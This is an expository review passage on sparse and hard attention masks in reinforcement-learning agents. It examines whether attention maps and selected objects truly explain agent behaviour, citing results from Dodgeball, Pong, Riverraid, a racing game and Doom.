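*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) adds hard selection to a relational agent modelled on that of Zambaldi and colleagues. For each pair of entities in each layer, the network computes a probability of keeping the link, then draws a 0 or a 1. A 0 removes the link before the attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

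An entity can still reach the output indirectly, so they count all the paths from the entities to the final summary. The calculation resembles attention rollout, with each link counted as 0 or 1. An extra term in the training loss pushes the share of open paths towards a target α:

mask loss = (α − open paths / possible paths)², averaged over states

With α = 0.05, the agent should keep about 5% of the possible paths. Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten games and tested them on new levels. These are the average returns in four of the games:

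| Game | Ordinary attention, training levels | Ordinary attention, new levels | Sparse attention, training levels | Sparse attention, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 3.85 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Chaser | 3.19 | 2.71 | 9.33 | 8.73 |
| Maze | 5.78 | 4.88 | 9.77 | 5.41 |
| CoinRun | 9.68 | 8.42 | 9.51 | 8.84 |

Sparse attention did better than ordinary attention on new levels in all ten games, though the difference was small in some. Horsch and colleagues present this as better generalization, but in Dodgeball and Chaser most of the gain also appeared on the training levels, so the sparse agents had mostly just learned the games better. In Maze, the return rose by 4 points on the training levels and by only 0.5 on new ones. Cutting most of the paths evidently did not stop the agent from learning things that apply only to its training levels.

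In the attention maps for Dodgeball, the sparse agent attends to its immediate surroundings, as hoped, while the ordinary agent also attends to distant enemies and parts of the walls. But Horsch and colleagues compared these maps only by eye, in a few frames. The training objective can also make maps sharper, as the entropy penalty did in Atari agents. In *TaskSense* (2026), an agent's attention focused on the legs of a simulated cheetah, but became diffuse without an extra objective that trains the network to infer actions from its observations. The agent scored 490 on average in scenes with visual distractions, against 397 for the same type of agent without the attention module. In ordinary scenes it scored 708 against 777, so limiting the input can lower scores when there is little to filter out.

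A mask can also be the same in every state. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) gave agents useful measurements plus 40 irrelevant ones and multiplied each by a learned weight between 0 and 1. The agents' average performance across 12 control tasks was close to that of agents given only the useful measurements. This mask did as well as or better than one that changes with the state.

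In an easy reaching task, nearly all the weights ended up close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, they stayed between these extremes, though the useful measurements still tended to have higher weights. As with the entropy penalty, later layers can amplify measurements that have small weights. Such a mask shows what the agent tends to ignore in the task as a whole, but it does not completely exclude any measurement.

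### Blanking out everything but the objects

The masks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) involve no learning. An object detector finds the objects in an Atari frame, and the system blanks out the rest before the picture reaches the agent. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and others replace each object with a plain box. (Not every object mask is a limit of this kind. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) gives a robot policy masks as hints and leaves every pixel available.)

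Blüml and colleagues used Pong to test whether the masks stop agents from watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Agents trained on ordinary pictures won the normal game by 21 points but lost by about 4 when the opponent stopped moving while the ball travelled away from it. Agents whose masks kept the objects' appearance still won by 20 in that altered game, and by 21 when the opponent was invisible. The opponent's paddle is an object, so the masks had left it in the picture throughout training. These agents could therefore have learned to depend on the paddle, and the mask alone could not have shown that they did not.

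The opposite problem occurs in the game Riverraid, where the masks remove the river, whose banks the player has to avoid. Masked agents still scored about 8,000, slightly more than agents that could see the river. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river's course, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,900, while the agents with ordinary pictures still scored 6,700. The masked agents had probably learned the river's usual course during training, so an object missing from every input can still affect how an agent behaves.

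### How an excluded object can still have an effect

In Mott and colleagues' agent, information can also spread before attention selects anything. As in Box-World, each grid position describes a whole region of the picture, here about 36 pixels wide. The memory in this part of the network can pass information one position further at every step. Information about an enemy could therefore reach any position on the screen within about 26 steps, or less than two seconds of play. Nobody has measured how far it spreads in practice. The action network also has a memory, and no current map shows its contents.

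Hard selection leaks information in a less obvious way, because the choice of patches is itself information. Tang and colleagues trained their agent from scratch in a version of the racing game with random noise as the background. All ten selected patches lay on the noise and none on the road, yet the agent averaged 577 points. With 20 patches, the score rose to 660. The controller receives only the patches' positions, but if the selected patches are never on the road, their positions show where the road is not. Someone who took the attention map literally would conclude that this agent drives without using the road.

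*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes this leak precisely for classifiers in which a selector and a predictor train together. If the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers, the selector can convey the answer through its choice of a single feature, whatever that feature contains.

A selector can also fail by leaving out features that determine which other features matter. In Box-World, for instance, a selector could look at the key the player holds and pass on only the position of the matching lock. The controller would walk to the right lock, but the list of selected objects would not include the key. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that a selector trained with the usual objective can leave out such features without losing accuracy.

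That method fills the gaps with random values instead of blanks, so the predictor cannot easily detect the mask's pattern. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) selects features step by step, basing each choice only on the features already selected, and proves that this prevents leaks. An agent built that way would have to select the held key before it could use the key to find the lock.

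### Included but perhaps unused

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) took hard selection further. Its agent divides the frame into about a dozen regions, each of similar colour, and passes the position of just one to the controller. In the racing game, it usually selects the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie in the direction of the next turn. The controller does not need a description of the region, because the agent nearly always selects the same kind.

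Pinto and Tavares also trained their agent on a task from the game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs. The agent ignored the fireballs. It selected the monster farthest to the right and moved from side to side in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. It scored 931, which was not significantly different from the 959 scored by a retrained version of Tang and colleagues' agent (p = 0.41). Tang and colleagues' agent does select fireballs, which they had described as attention to what is critical for the task. Pinto and Tavares suggest that its controller may also rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireballs' positions. A version of their own agent that passes on ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs, so their positions can be useful.

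Agents may also select an object only as a reference point. Tang and colleagues found that their Doom agent often attended to the portrait of the player's face at the bottom of the screen, and they think this helps it judge the distance to fireballs. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a robot that chooses where to look and generally grasps the right object only when looking at it. During one task, the robot sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that had always been roughly straight ahead when the researchers collected the training data.

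The narrow bottleneck makes such explanations fairly easy to test. Just before the selected coordinates reach the controller in Tang and colleagues' Doom agent, a researcher could replace those of the fireballs with coordinates from another moment and leave the rest unchanged. If the agent kept dodging equally well, the fireballs on its attention map would explain little about how it survives.
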